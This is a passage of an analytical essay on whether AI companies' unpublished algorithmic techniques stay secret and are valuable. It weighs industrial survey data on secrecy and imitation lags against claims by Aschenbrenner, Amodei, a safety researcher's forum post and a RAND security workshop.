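In a 1994 survey, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked managers of about 1,500 industrial research laboratories what share of their recent innovations each method had protected effectively. In results published in 2000, the average for secrecy was about half, for both products and processes. That figure covers all recent innovations, including those the firm never disclosed, which a count of published techniques would miss. But each manager decided what "effective" meant, so some may have counted secrecy that lasted only six months.

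### How rivals find out

Levin and colleagues also asked how well different methods work for learning about a competitor's technology, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Way of learning | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
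| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Independent research ranks first, but the question was about learning what a competitor had done. A manager who helped test the questionnaire described research devoted to working that out. A firm doing such research already knows there is something to find, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI previewed o1. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that competitors will find a secret technique without help.

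Managers may also underrate conversation as a way techniques spread, because they are not part of it. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how engineers need is too specialised for anyone to have published. An engineer who lacks it must develop it or ask someone who has it, often an engineer at a competitor. Engineers who trade know-how this way have little reason to tell the head of research. A technique learned this way has spread by diffusion rather than independent rediscovery.

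Industries also varied widely around the average. Levin and colleagues sorted them into three groups. In one group of 43 industries, hiring a competitor's researchers was the best way to learn about a new process, scoring 5.1 against 4.6 for independent research. AI companies, which regularly hire from one another, may be more like this group than like the average manufacturer.

### How long it takes

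The economist Edwin Mansfield reported in 1985, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

These figures can be put into the formula for the gain from secrecy, min(*R*, *D*) − *A*, where *R* is the time a rival needs to find the technique on its own, *D* is the time until it is using the technique through diffusion, and *A* is the time it needs to adopt the technique from a paper. If a rival learns the details after 12 months and then takes as long to adopt them as it would have with a paper, *D* is 12 months plus *A*, so *A* cancels and the innovator gains 12 months. The gain is smaller if the rival finds the technique sooner on its own, and larger if the leaked details are less complete than a paper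 would have been.

A firm may never find out that a rival has learned its secret, so some leaks probably happened earlier than firms believed. Mansfield's firms worked before email and online code repositories, so modern AI companies might lose a technique much sooner.

A competitor may know how an innovation works before it can use it. Levin and colleagues asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table counts industries by their median answer for unpatented innovations.

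| Unpatented innovation | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical process | 74 | 47 | 8 |
| Major process | 22 | 84 | 23 |
| Typical product | 85 | 39 | 5 |
| Major product | 25 | 89 | 15 |

In 110 of 127 industries, the median manager thought that copying a major unpatented process would cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development. In some of those industries, the median estimate was more than the innovator had spent.

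In manufacturing, competitors took longer to duplicate major innovations than typical ones, which suggests that the more valuable techniques are, to some extent, also harder to find. If the same is true in AI, counting every technique equally will understate the value of secrecy. But part of the delay in manufacturing comes from building plant and machinery, whereas an AI company that already has the chips can try a new training method within days.

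### The claim that AI secrets are worth a great deal

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. He argued that within a few years the algorithmic breakthroughs then under way would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold.

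Aschenbrenner's estimate depends on how long the lead lasts. He estimated that better algorithms increase computing efficiency by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year, and expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. At that rate, a two-year lead gives a 10-fold advantage in efficiency, and a four-year lead gives a 100-fold advantage. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months, which would give only a 1.5-fold advantage.

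The short gap is consistent with his view, because he expected a large gap only if the companies stopped leaking, and he thought their security was terrible. According to *Situational Awareness*, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and staff talked about their work at San Francisco parties. He blamed leaks for letting competitors keep up, while people who think secrecy is futile would say that competitors came up with the same ideas themselves, and a small gap in performance fits both explanations.

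Aschenbrenner said much less about how soon competitors would find the breakthroughs on their own. He assumed that without those breakthroughs Chinese companies would get stuck when they ran short of training data, and he named reinforcement learning as one likely solution. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement-learning algorithm four months before the essays appeared. This makes his assumption doubtful, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek would have built a reasoning model without seeing o1.

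He did think that the secrets could be protected, since only dozens of people need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. He cited trading firms such as Jane Street, which had kept their edge even though people in the industry told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe it out. The example is weaker than it looks. Jane Street had sued a competitor two months earlier, alleging that two former traders had taken a valuable strategy there. Trading firms also often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, while California generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Successful trading firms are also a biased sample, because a firm that lost its edge through a leak would probably not be among them.

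Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar claim at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, saying that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of only a few lines of code. The sum is believable, since a trick that saved a tenth of a $1 billion computing bill would be worth that much. But the trick would save the company the same amount even if every competitor used it too. Estimating the value of keeping it secret would require knowing how many competitors already had it and how soon the others would.

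### The claim that there is little to hide

In the 2026 forum post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck argues that AI companies don't have "that much secret sauce". Buck is a safety researcher who works outside the companies but often talks to their staff. His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind, although their developers have less computing power and worse data.

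Buck also estimates that the inside knowledge he would gain by joining a leading AI company would be about as useful to him as getting all AI news and rumours 2.5 months earlier than he does now. The median answer from company staff he asked was similar. He is judging how much the information would help him reduce the risks from AI, not how long secrets last. He considers algorithms and architectures the least important kind of inside knowledge for this purpose, behind safety methods and early access to new models, so a training trick that saves a company $100 million might add nothing to his estimate.

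Buck acknowledges in a footnote that developers probably trained open-weight models partly on the outputs of stronger models, so their scores overstate how close their algorithms are to the frontier. This weakens the post's argument from open-weight models. One commenter had the impression that companies had successfully kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and could not reconcile this with the small gap in performance. The commenter suggested that copying outputs might explain more than Buck allowed, that open-weight models might be worse than they seem, or that the secrets might not matter much.

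Buck does name some important secrets, including the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022 and which describe how best to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the result. The published record generally credits DeepMind alone, so if he is right, the result looks like a singleton there even though at least three companies had it. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have found it separately, since several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could have brought the knowledge with them.

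Buck also gives a negative result as an example. He thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough to bring massive gains. Knowing which expensive experiment to skip would be valuable to a competitor, but failures are rarely published, are hard to detect from a finished model, and don't appear in lists of published techniques.

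His third example is OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning to train models on chains of thought. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about it, which matches the second-hand account of o1's release. The two reports could come from the same person, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

Buck notes that all these secrets have since become public. He suspects that companies hold fewer such secrets now, but he can compare only the old ones that came out with the current ones he has heard about. A technique that a company has guarded well since 2023 would be missing from both groups. Interviews with insiders can therefore have the same selection bias as the published record, a bias that a survey of everything a firm had invented would avoid.

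### RAND's experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted a wider group of 20 specialists in AI research, safety, hardware and security at a RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Half took part remotely. Each specialist first completed a written assessment of what different attackers could do and how well five levels of security would stop them. RAND combined their yes-or-no ratings into five-point scores, then compared the strength of attacks and defences to see where a proposed level was too weak or too strict.

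The specialists ranked human intelligence above other threats. This covers bribery, planted job candidates and coaxing information out of employees. They thought even a lone amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or careless former employees.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also conclude that a technique's strategic value is not strongly correlated with how easy it is to defend. They base this judgement partly on participants' remarks about leaks in conversation and partly on the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which Google published in 2017 rather than trying to keep it secret. Nobody at the workshop scored techniques for value.

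It is still plausible and is compatible with the finding that manufacturers take longer to copy major innovations. An idea can be very hard to think of but very easy to repeat, in which case *R* is long and *D* may be short. Secrecy is then worth a lot if the company can prevent leaks and very little otherwise. RAND's specialists were well placed to judge the risk of leaks. The study leaves each company to judge the likelihood of independent discovery, so it provides no evidence about *R*.

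### Who is in a position to know

An employee may be able to count an AI company's unpublished techniques, but can't see how many of them competitors also use. If two companies each have 20 unpublished techniques and 15 are the same, staff at both will honestly report 20 valuable secrets, although each company has only five that the other lacks. Many employees don't know how many unpublished techniques their own company has. Buck notes that AI companies restrict some information internally, though he thinks that being a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

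Aschenbrenner and Amodei both had reasons to stress the value of secrets. Each wanted the US government to help protect AI companies, and Amodei, as a chief executive, also benefits if investors believe his company knows things others don't. Their claims may still be true, since a company with valuable secrets would want the same help. Buck has no product to sell, but he writes that his contacts in AI safety usually share only what their employers would approve of. He adds that other researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important leaks.

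People also disagree about what is secret. Buck thinks outsiders know very little about how the leading companies train a model's character, while another reader replied that this work is already fairly open. A more important disagreement is about whether secrets pass between companies. Buck believes relatively little has been widely known across the leading companies but not public. The commenter who thought companies had kept many secrets believes much more information flows between the companies than from them to open-weight developers. If the commenter is right, secrecy does little to keep a large company ahead of its main rivals but still keeps techniques from everyone else, including small groups that might misuse them.

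Researchers who have worked at two of these companies could help settle this by reporting how many of the first company's unpublished techniques the second was already using when they arrived. An anonymous survey could collect that number without asking anyone to name a technique. Earlier recruits would have brought some of the shared techniques with them, so the number would measure how exclusive the secrets were, but not how often companies had found them independently. Even this survey would be difficult, because confidentiality agreements bind the few people who have seen both sets of secrets.
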